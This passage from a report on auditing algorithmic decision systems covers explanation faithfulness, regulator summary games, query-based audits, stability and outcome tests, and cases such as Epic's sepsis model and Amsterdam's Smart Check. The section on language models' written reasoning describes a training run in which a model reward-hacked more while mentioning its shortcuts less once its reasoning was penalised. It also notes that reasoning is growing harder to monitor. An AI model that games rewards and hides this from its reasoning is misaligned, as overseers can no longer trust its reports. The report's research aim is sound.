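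To state the result exactly, call an explanation bad if its rule disagrees with the model in at least a share γ of its region, where γ is less than a third. The auditor estimates the share of explanations that are bad. It allows itself a margin of error on this share and another on the cut-off γ, both below 1/48, and ε is the larger of the two. Let λ now be the share of cases in the smallest region. Under mild conditions on the data, and if λ is small compared with the margins, then for every method of auditing there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. The auditor's estimate falls outside the margins with probability at least one third whenever the sample size satisfies

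n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, the right-hand side grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The proof uses c₁ = 8, so with ε = 0.01, making the smallest region a thousand times smaller raises the bound about 575 times. Because c₀ is small, the bound for a region holding a millionth of cases is far below a million. The figure of a million is the average cost of one hit, whereas the theorem concerns how quickly the cost of a full audit grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditing method that works reliably with a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ, so auditors can check explanations with large regions.

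The region an explanation covers can shrink quickly as the number of features grows. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 14 features, that limit is less than one case in a million. Real data needn't behave like this, but Bordt and colleagues note that decision systems typically describe people with dozens or hundreds of features.

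The theorem describes the worst case, so some audits will be easier. It also doesn't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. More importantly for a regulator, the theorem assumes that the auditor can't choose the cases. An auditor who can submit invented applicants to the model can put them all inside the region, although the result means little unless they resemble real applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such checks would be workable only if the auditor had more access to the model. They add that passing is necessary for trusting explanations but not sufficient, because an explanation can fit the model closely and still mislead.

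Bordt and colleagues argue that a regulator with this access should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups on data it chooses. This is good advice about explanations the provider selected, but it goes too far if it means rejecting all explanations, since DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to learn which parts of an X-ray to test. Bordt and colleagues accept that the tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. A regulator that can query the model can produce explanations itself and use them to decide what to test.

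### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not give the actual reasons for a decision, even though an official might read it that way. The small credit models that AlMarri and colleagues tested gave reasons that often disagreed with SHAP. This doesn't prove that the models' reasons were unfaithful, because SHAP isn't the ground truth either. Stronger evidence comes from cases where researchers can see what a model did and compare it with what the model wrote.

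Google described such a case in October 2026. Developers train language models partly by scoring their work, and a model sometimes learns shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the model used 61% fewer terms related to shortcuts, even though signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

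In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the score, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Written reasoning can therefore still reveal a fault, but reasoning that mentions no fault is weak evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model was trained, which an official can't infer from the text. A regulator that plans to rely on written reasoning should ask the provider whether anyone scored or penalised that reasoning during training.

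A model's written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants to monitor what happens inside the models.

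One tool translates a language model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a list of internal numbers into a description and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the result is to the original numbers, the better the pair scores. The researchers acknowledge that this does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main findings by other methods. The tool has still been useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly treated an English-speaking user as Russian, the descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

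Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to recover the numbers and still be wrong about what those numbers do. They prefer tests in which researchers change the internal activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This kind of test provides much better evidence, but it took a lot of human work for one question.

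Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran tests of this kind. The tool indicated that a model writing a couplet planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show a causal connection, but not that the tool has described the model's state correctly. They also worry that a regulator might treat a missing description as proof of innocence. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

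### Readable models and processing records

The interpretable models that Rudin recommends would avoid most of these problems. A rule like the lender's points rule is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model. The rule applies to everyone, so an auditor can check it against any case. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to such models, though they knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial settings. They conclude that a regulator unwilling to leave the provider any discretion would have to forbid opaque models. The downside of such a ban depends on how much accuracy the simpler models lose.

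A regulator that takes this route should ask for the whole rule, because one correct summary of the points rule could put income first and another could put debt first. It should also run some real cases through the published rule, since a provider may publish one rule and use another, as the Dutch probation service did with OxRec without realising it. If the results match the recorded scores, the regulator has good evidence that the explanation is faithful, but it still doesn't know whether people who score 80 repay their loans more often than people who score 65.

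Another approach is to build the explanation from records the system makes while processing a case. The lender's software could log the source of each figure, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and what the loan officer did next. An explanation assembled from this log reports what happened, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. It can also cover steps that SHAP leaves out. The applicant with the misrecorded debt could learn which credit agency supplied the wrong figure, and a regulator could see that the officer spent only ten seconds on her file.

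An explanation based on a log is reliable only if the log is complete and the provider cannot alter it later. If the model is opaque, the log will show that certain figures produced a score of 65, but not why. For a system of written rules, though, a log can give a complete and faithful account of a decision. Michigan's MiDAS could have accurately logged every step from the mismatched wage report to the finding of fraud, even when the woman it accused had never seen the questionnaire and had not meant to deceive anyone.

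## Which summary of a model a regulator should ask for

A regulator that chooses the explanation method before seeing any results still has to decide what the explanation should show. Nobody can take in a credit model with hundreds of inputs, so the regulator will see only a short summary. Economists and computer scientists have worked out mathematically which summaries are useful. Their advice is good for a regulator that suspects a particular problem, but some of it assumes knowledge about the system that may not exist if the system is unverified.

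### A game between a regulator and a lender

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a lender that can build a complicated model and a regulator that can't follow it. Their goals differ somewhat. For example, the lender may care only about accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between racial groups. In the paper's 2023 revision, the regulator first announces what a summary of the model must look like. The lender then trains the model it likes best among those that meet this requirement.

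The summary is a linear projection. The regulator picks a few variables x₁ to xₖ and fits a simple formula to the model's predictions f(x), choosing the weights β that minimise the average value of

(f(x) − β₀ − β₁x₁ − … − βₖxₖ)²

The regulator fits the formula to the model's predictions, not to who repaid.

Their Proposition 1 gives the outcome of the game. The lender uses the model

f̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + r(x)

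where the regulator has set the β weights, and r(x) is the part of the lender's favourite model that no linear formula in those variables can reproduce. The regulator therefore controls everything the summary shows, and the lender controls the rest. Stricter weights don't change r(x). It is uncorrelated with the chosen variables, so the lender can minimise its error on that part separately, whatever the regulator demands.

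In this version, the lender tries to minimise its squared prediction error, so the part the regulator can't see is as accurate as the lender can make it. That is close to assuming that the system works, since a real lender might be careless or predict the wrong thing. In the 2021 version, by contrast, some lenders deliberately distort their predictions, for instance by giving better scores to people who use a lot of their available credit and pay high fees.

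### A fault that the summary doesn't show

Suppose repayment depends on two independent facts. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant has never defaulted, which is true of half the applicants. Let x₂ be 1 if she has a home-equity line of credit, a borrowing facility secured on her house, which is true of 30%. The correct probability of repayment is

f = 0.5 + 0.2(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.1(x₂ − 0.3)

A faulty model has −0.1 instead of 0.1, so it treats the credit line as a bad sign when it is a good one.

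| Applicant | Share of applicants | Correct prediction | Faulty prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted, credit line | 15% | 67% | 53% |
| Never defaulted, no credit line | 35% | 57% | 63% |
| Past default, credit line | 15% | 47% | 33% |
| Past default, no credit line | 35% | 37% | 43% |

If the regulator asks for a summary by past default, it will get the same summary for both models. For people who have never defaulted, the correct model's average prediction is 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 57% = 60%, and the faulty model's is 0.3 × 53% + 0.7 × 63% = 60%. For people with a past default, both models' average prediction is 40%.

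The two models' predictions differ by 0.2(x₂ − 0.3). The fault adds the average square of this difference, 0.2² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0084, to the mean squared error. The correct model has an error of 0.2379, and predicting 50% for everyone would give 0.25, so the fault removes about 69% of the model's advantage over that guess. If the lender approves anyone with a prediction of at least 60%, the correct model approves only people who have never defaulted and have a credit line. The faulty model refuses those people and approves people who have never defaulted but have no credit line.

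A summary of the model's average predictions for people with and without a credit line would reveal this fault. The correct model averages 57% for people with a credit line and 47% for people without one, while the faulty model averages 43% and 53%.

Neither summary would reveal some other faults. Suppose a model adds 0.4(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.3) to the correct formula, so that a credit line counts too much in favour of people who have never defaulted and counts against everyone else. The averages for each fact taken separately stay the same, as does a linear summary that uses both, but this fault also adds 0.0084 to the error. Blattner and colleagues show in the 2021 version that a well-chosen summary can remove a disagreement completely if it has at least as many dimensions as the disagreement. In their lending example, a summary with two numbers is no longer enough when the lender also wants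 to distort how two variables combine.

### Average behaviour or a suspected problem

Many explanation tools are designed to account for as much of a model's behaviour as possible. In the example, past default accounts for about 83% of the variation in each model's predictions. A general summary limited to one variable would therefore use past default and would not show the fault.

Blattner and colleagues recommend a targeted summary, which uses the variables that best predict the difference between the model the lender would choose and the model the regulator would choose. Their Theorem 2 shows that this is the best choice when the lender and regulator disagree about what the right predictions are. A regulator worried about a racial gap should look at the variables that best predict a person's race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

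Targeting also affects whether the regulator should allow complicated models at all. According to their Theorem 1, a complicated model with a required summary is better for the regulator than a simple model if the disagreement is easier to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model. In the example, a rule that lenders may use only past default would add 0.0021 to the error, because it leaves out the credit line. Allowing a complicated model but checking only its summary on past default could add 0.0084 if the lender prefers the faulty version, so the simple rule is better. Checking the summary on the credit line instead would reduce the added error to zero, which makes the complicated model better.

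If the lender preferred a weight of 0.05 on the credit line instead of 0.1, its model's error would rise by only about 0.0005, and the regulator should allow the model even with the wrong summary. The case for Rudin's interpretable models is therefore strongest when the regulator has good reason to distrust the lender and doesn't know where to look.

Blattner and colleagues make an exception for cases where both sides agree on the right predictions and differ only over which people matter most. A hospital cares about its own patients, while a vendor builds its model for a wider population. A flexible enough model can make the right predictions for everyone, so there is no reason to restrict it. This holds only if the vendor has enough data on patients like the hospital's. Blattner and colleagues explicitly leave that problem out, but a regulator has to consider it because Epic's sepsis tool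 and the Public Safety Assessment both had problems with populations that differed from the training data.

### The credit card study

To try this on real data, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained gradient-boosted trees on over 200,000 of these borrowers to predict repayment over two years from 518 features, and tested them on the rest. The models did not use race, but the researchers estimated from names and addresses who belonged to a minority. The regulator in the study wanted accurate predictions and a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority borrowers. It could fix the weights in a five-variable summary.

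The table shows the lender's best model under each policy. The approval gap is how much more often the lender approves majority borrowers than minority borrowers when it requires a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Policy | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
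| Simple model with five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complicated model, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complicated model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The general summary included variables that record credit trouble, such as the share of a person's accounts that were ever overdue. The targeted summary included broader signs of access to credit, such as the average credit limit on a person's cards. Both policies did better than the simple model on fairness and accuracy together, which supports the main claim.

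The near-zero approval gap is less impressive than it looks, because much of the difference in approvals depends on where the 85% threshold happens to fall. The gap in average scores, which the regulator in the study was trying to reduce, fell only from 4.6 to 4.0 points when the researchers switched to the targeted summary. The simple model was also a weak comparison. A logistic regression that used only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, which is lower than the simple model's and equal to that of the complicated model with a targeted summary. The commercial score is itself the output of another model, so this regression isn't fully transparent, but a simple model could probably do better than one that uses five variables chosen by an algorithm.

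Targeting made little difference in a second test, where the regulator cared about how well the model would predict in a recession. The error in the recession was 0.1778 without restriction, 0.1564 with a general summary and 0.1555 with a targeted one. Both summaries relied largely on records of past credit trouble. The recession was hypothetical. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a credit card would all default in a recession and that none of them would otherwise.

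### If the regulator doesn't know the right weights

Assumption 4 of the theory is that the regulator learns the true relation between people's data and their outcomes. It needs this to decide which weights to demand. In the credit study, the researchers got the regulator's weights by training its ideal model on the same borrowers and repayment records that the lender had. A real regulator with those records could simply compare the lender's predictions with who repaid.

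Blattner and colleagues make the assumption to separate the effects of complexity from those of missing information. The 2021 version relaxes it only partly. The regulator doesn't know the true relation when it writes the rules, but by the time of the audit it can see what the lender learned from its training data.

Without this knowledge, the regulator can't tell whether it has found a fault, even if it asks about the right feature. Suppose it asks for a summary on the credit line and learns that having one lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 10 points. Intuition doesn't help much in judging whether that effect is wrong. Blattner and colleagues give home-equity lines as an example of something that could be a good sign when the economy is healthy and a bad sign in a recession.

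The advice about where to look still partly applies. To find the variables most closely related to race, a regulator needs data on race but not on repayment. It can then see how the model treats those variables, but it can't tell how much of a gap in scores reflects real differences in repayment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) suggests another way to decide where to look. It argues that the distribution of a system's errors across groups can give clues about whether a decision-maker chose its proxies to suit itself. But someone has to know the outcomes to count the errors.

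A regulator can also still learn from comparing lenders. If two lenders with similar applicants give the credit line opposite weights, at least one of them must be wrong about those applicants. The regulator won't know which, but it can ask both about that weight.

Partial knowledge can be enough to justify a restriction. If the regulator fixes the weight on the credit line at its best guess, which is off by e, it adds 0.21e² to the error. If it leaves the weight to a lender that distorts it by Δ, the lender adds 0.21Δ². The regulator should therefore impose its guess only if it expects to be closer to the right weight than the lender. The faulty model is off by 0.2. A regulator that was off by 0.1 would cut the added error by three quarters, while one that was off by 0.3 would more than double it. A more cautious regulator could reject only the weights it is confident are wrong. If it knew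 from other lenders' records that the right weight was between 0 and 0.2, it could reject −0.1 without claiming to know that the right weight was 0.1.

Without outcome data, a regulator can check only whether a model's weights match the regulator's own beliefs about what they should be. If those beliefs are mistaken, a lender could pass the check by making its model worse. The regulator needs outcome data to base the required weights on more than a guess.

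### When to check the summary

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) extends this work to the timing of regulation. A regulator can restrict models before training, inspect the trained model before launch, or judge the results afterwards. In the paper's example, a lender chooses between a risky rule, a conservative rule and an imprecise rule that neither party likes. The regulator prefers the risky rule in good times and the conservative one in a downturn, but the lender always prefers the risky one. Before choosing, the lender gets data that indicate either that good times are likely or that a downturn is certain.

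With no regulation, the regulator's average payoff is 2. A heavy penalty for bad results leaves it at 2, because the lender plays safe even when good times are likely. Inspecting the chosen rule in light of the lender's data raises the payoff to 2.75, minus the cost of the inspection. If the regulator inspects only after a bad result, it can get the same behaviour for a quarter of the expected cost, because the threat of an inspection is enough to change what the lender does. Waiting for a bad result would be a poor choice where one failure could do serious harm.

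Inspecting a model works only if the regulator asks for the right summary of it. The risky and conservative rules might resemble each other more than either resembles the imprecise rule. A summary of overall behaviour would then help the regulator identify the imprecise rule, which the lender was never going to use, but not distinguish the other two. Gillis and colleagues also acknowledge that inspecting models before launch may be less useful when the regulator can't see the training data and knows little about what they contain. In that case, limiting which models lenders may train can be more valuable.

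They also discuss stress tests, in which a regulator runs the model on selected cases instead of summarising it on selected variables. These may be easier to carry out. A regulator could, for example, write ten applications from people with credit lines and see which ones the lender approves.

### How many questions an auditor needs to ask

An auditor who can submit invented applications may need very few of them to check a model if each decision comes with an explanation. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculated how many are needed. Their auditor knows what type of model the provider uses but not its details, and submits one case at a time, receiving a decision and an explanation for each. The calculation assumes that both are truthful, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found can be very hard to check from outside.

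The property under audit is feature sensitivity, meaning whether changing only one feature can change the decision. An auditor might check this for an applicant's sex, or for a postcode that could stand in for race. Yadav and colleagues take all pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and measure the share that get different decisions.

They chose a property that an auditor can determine entirely by querying the model. To measure accuracy, an auditor who knew the model's decision on every possible application would still need to know who repaid. In the credit-line example, with approval at 60%, changing whether a person has a credit line changes the decision for everyone who has never defaulted. This is true of both the correct model and the faulty one, so the audit would give the same result for both.

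The simplest method uses no explanations. The auditor submits random pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspect feature and stops if any pair gets two different decisions. If more than a share ε of such pairs would get different decisions, the auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs to find one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 300 pairs.

For a linear model, one query that returns a counterfactual explanation is enough to tell whether the model uses a particular feature. Yadav and colleagues define the counterfactual as the nearest case with a different decision, measured by straight-line distance. A linear model's decision boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, and each feature changes in proportion to its weight. A feature that stays the same therefore has a weight of zero.

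The lender's points rule from earlier is linear, so this method would work on it. The rule adds 1 point for each £1,000 of income, subtracts 2 for each £1,000 of debt and adds 3 for each year in the job. The applicant with 65 points needs 15 more. If £1,000 and one year count as equal distances, the nearest successful applicant earns about £1,070 more, owes about £2,140 less and has 3.2 more years in the job, but has the same postcode. This shows that the rule uses income, debt and years in the job and ignores postcode. Different units would change the amounts, but not which features change.

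The method depends on this kind of counterfactual. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, which is more useful advice than changing everything slightly. But an auditor who read that answer the same way would wrongly conclude that the rule ignores debt.

Other explanations help an auditor less in the worst case. An anchor describes a region around a case and says that the model gives the same decision everywhere in that region. A truthful anchor may reveal nothing beyond the decision itself. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision, and the auditor may have to explore every path.

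| Model | Explanation | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | On the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs |
| Linear | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear, d features | Anchor | On the order of d × log(1/ε), about the same as learning the model without explanations |
| Decision tree | Path through the tree | On the order of the number of nodes |

The averages are much better. With typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model of people's incomes to the same precision. They also ran their decision-tree method 1,000 times on each of several trees, and the results below are for the deepest ones.

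| Data | Suspect feature | Nodes in tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest type | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

These averages are for finding a feature that the tree uses. All the trees in the experiment contained the feature, and the method stops as soon as it appears in a path. To establish that a tree never uses a person's sex, the auditor would have to go through the whole tree, which can take far more work than finding that it does.

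The one-query result also does not count the provider's work in finding the nearest counterfactual. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the difficulty of computing these explanations varies greatly with the type of model and explanation, and is unknown in many cases. Yadav and colleagues give no similar shortcut for gradient-boosted trees, which dominate credit benchmarks. An auditor can still use the 300 random pairs for those models.

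## Tests that show whether a system works

An audit needs a claim to test, and the right test depends on the claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing the available evidence against a specified claim, for a stated part of the system and by stated criteria. "The fraud model works" is too vague, but an auditor can decide in advance what evidence would count against "at least 8% of the claimants the model flags this year are committing fraud."

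| Method | What it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of code and data | The specification, software, training records and some worked cases | Whether the software follows its specification and had suitable data to learn from | Whether its predictions come true |
| Stability test | Pairs of inputs that should get the same answer | That a system is too inconsistent to be valid | Whether a consistent system is right |
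| Outcome test | A random sample of cases and the truth about each | How well the system predicts in the population sampled | Whether using it does any good |
| Comparison | The same cases judged by staff or a simple rule | Whether the system improves on the alternative | Whether either is good enough |
| Randomised trial | Authority to choose by lot which cases the system handles | What difference using the system makes | Whether the effect will last or occur elsewhere |
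| Monitoring | A steady supply of outcomes after launch | Whether performance has changed | How to prevent harm before the change shows |

Reviewing code and data is often the quickest of these tests because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Such reviews exposed OxRec's swapped formulas and Idaho's missing records. But they depend on developers having kept good records, and *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that many developers regard documenting their data as optional and a waste of time.

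### Submitting the same person twice

In a stability test, an auditor changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output changes. The auditor needs neither outcome data nor the provider's cooperation. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer job applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles. Employers can use the results to rank candidates. The auditors bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and submitted the files of 94 graduate students at New York University.

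The auditors then measured the correlation between pairs of scores for the same students. A correlation of 1 means both sets of scores rank the students identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. They set 0.90 as the bare minimum, a standard psychologists have proposed for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Each product scores several traits, so the table gives its lowest and highest correlations.

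| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of a résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Some of these changes may be legitimate, since people edit their profiles over time and a profile doesn't contain the same text as a résumé. Both companies, however, let employers compare candidates across the two. Crystal's changes with file format are harder to excuse. When students submitted a PDF instead of plain text, their steadiness scores roughly doubled for some and roughly halved for others. Humantic AI handled different formats well, but if a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, it apparently took its information from the profile instead. The auditors ran the résumés with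 and without links four months apart, so changes to the software or the profiles may explain part of the difference in scores.

Instability limits how accurate a score can be. If the errors in two scores are independent, the correlation between the scores is the product of each score's correlation with the real trait. Crystal's dominance scores from résumés and from LinkedIn profiles correlated at 0.23. At least one of them must therefore correlate with real dominance at no more than √0.23, or about 0.48. An auditor can work this out without knowing how dominant the students are.

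Passing a stability test proves much less. Crystal gave identical scores to identical résumés a month apart, which shows only that the program hadn't changed. The address rule from the welfare agency example is stable even in world B, where it is no better than a lottery. Both hiring products report scores on a personality test called DiSC, whose website does not recommend it for screening job applicants. A product could measure DiSC traits consistently and still be useless for choosing whom to hire.

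### Finding out who committed fraud

If the welfare agency investigates 100 of its 1,000 flagged claimants, chosen at random, it should find about 15 frauds in world A and 2 in world B. Suppose it decides beforehand to keep the address rule if it finds at least 8. The chance of finding exactly k frauds is

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

where p is the share of fraudsters among flagged claimants and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100. With p = 0.15, adding up the chances for 0 to 7 frauds gives 1.2%. This is the risk that the agency scraps a useful rule in world A. With p = 0.02, the chances for 8 or more add up to 0.09%, which is the risk that it keeps a useless rule in world B. The formula treats each check as an independent draw. Since the agency would be picking 100 different people from only 1,000, the true risks are a little lower.

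A hundred checks are therefore enough to distinguish these two possibilities. If the agency made only 20 checks and kept the rule after finding 2 frauds, the risks would rise to 18% and 6%. The true share of frauds may also lie between the two possibilities. If the agency found exactly 8 frauds in 100 checks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and the agency would do better to check more people than to declare the rule a success.

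The agency has to choose the 100 people at random. If investigators choose the files that look most suspicious, the result will partly reflect their own judgement.

The agency also has to check people the rule did not flag. In a third world, 1,500 of the 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and the rule flags 150 of them. The agency would again find about 15 frauds among 100 flagged claimants, but it would find about as many among 100 claimants chosen at random. Checking only flagged people can't distinguish this world from world A. It also can't show how much fraud the rule misses, which is 50 cases out of 200 in world A and 180 out of 200 in world B.

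These extra checks are expensive where fraud is rare. A random sample of 500 unflagged claimants would contain about 3 fraudsters in world A and 10 in world B. If the agency used 6 fraudsters as the cutoff, it would still pick the wrong world about 6% of the time. It would also have investigated 500 people it had no particular reason to suspect, which is hard to justify if an investigation involves examining bank statements and visiting homes. Checking records the agency already holds would be less intrusive but would miss some fraud. Similarly, a lender would have to grant loans to some of the people it refuses, chosen at random, to find out who would have repaid.

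### Two versions of a sepsis model

Hospitals learn through ordinary treatment what happens to patients a model didn't flag. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan used records from 38,455 hospital stays to test the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They found an AUC of 0.63, well below the company's figures. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), gives enough numbers to fill in the same kind of table as for the address rule.

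| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,971 | 31,484 |
| Stays with sepsis | 843 (12%) | 1,709 (5%) |

A patient with an alert was about 1.8 times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. The same ratio for the address rule is 7.5 in world A and 1, which is no better than chance, in world B. The model was therefore only a little better than chance. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and it caught only 183 in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

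The difference between this result and Epic's own came largely from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. A model could do well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores produced after treatment had begun. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. An outcome test can therefore mislead if the auditor chooses the wrong outcome, just as a model can if its developers choose the wrong target.

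Results for this first version varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

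The old version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the lender's points rule does. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees. It is harder to explain, but in this case it predicts better, and the hospitals could show this without explaining either model.

The new version still needs testing wherever hospitals use it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With thresholds set this way, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged at the four sites would not have sepsis. When a condition is rare, a model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

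### Comparisons with people and simple rules

An accuracy figure means little until someone compares it with what would happen without the system. The sepsis researchers did this by counting only the predictions that came before a doctor ordered antibiotics or certain tests. The new version's AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so its predictions did more than reflect what doctors already suspected.

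Comparing two methods can take fewer checks than measuring either one, because only the cases they treat differently affect the comparison. Suppose the agency's caseworkers also flag 1,000 claimants, 700 of whom the address rule also flags. The rule and the caseworkers are either both right or both wrong about each of those 700, and about each of the 8,700 claimants neither flags. The agency can find out which makes fewer mistakes by checking a random sample of the other 600, but it won't learn how much fraud they both miss.

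The auditor should choose a measure of error before looking at the results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows why. Among people flagged by the city's first model, 40% of Dutch citizens and 33% of non-citizens did not need investigating, which suggests a bias against Dutch citizens. But among all the people who did not need investigating, the model flagged 26% of Dutch citizens and 44% of non-citizens, which suggests the opposite. A provider that chose its measure after seeing these results could have argued for either conclusion.

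### Amsterdam's live pilot

Amsterdam had developed the Smart Check model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers had been doing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to show people how each feature affects the score. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, described the model's reasons as "transparent and explainable".

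The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city removed most of this gap by giving some training cases more weight than others. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

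In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000. The register lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the claim that it can assess applications better than staff.

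Reviewers could have predicted part of this failure from the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the threshold would have fixed the excess flagging but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of that bias may have been chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, that difference would be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

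The pilot was a good reason not to replace the caseworkers with Smart Check, but it did not show that the caseworkers were doing well. The city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In Pulitzer Center's account of the pilot, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city unable to compare the two for bias.

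City officials could already see which features raised an applicant's Smart Check score before the pilot, but they had to try the model on live applications to learn that it was no improvement.

### Deciding by lot

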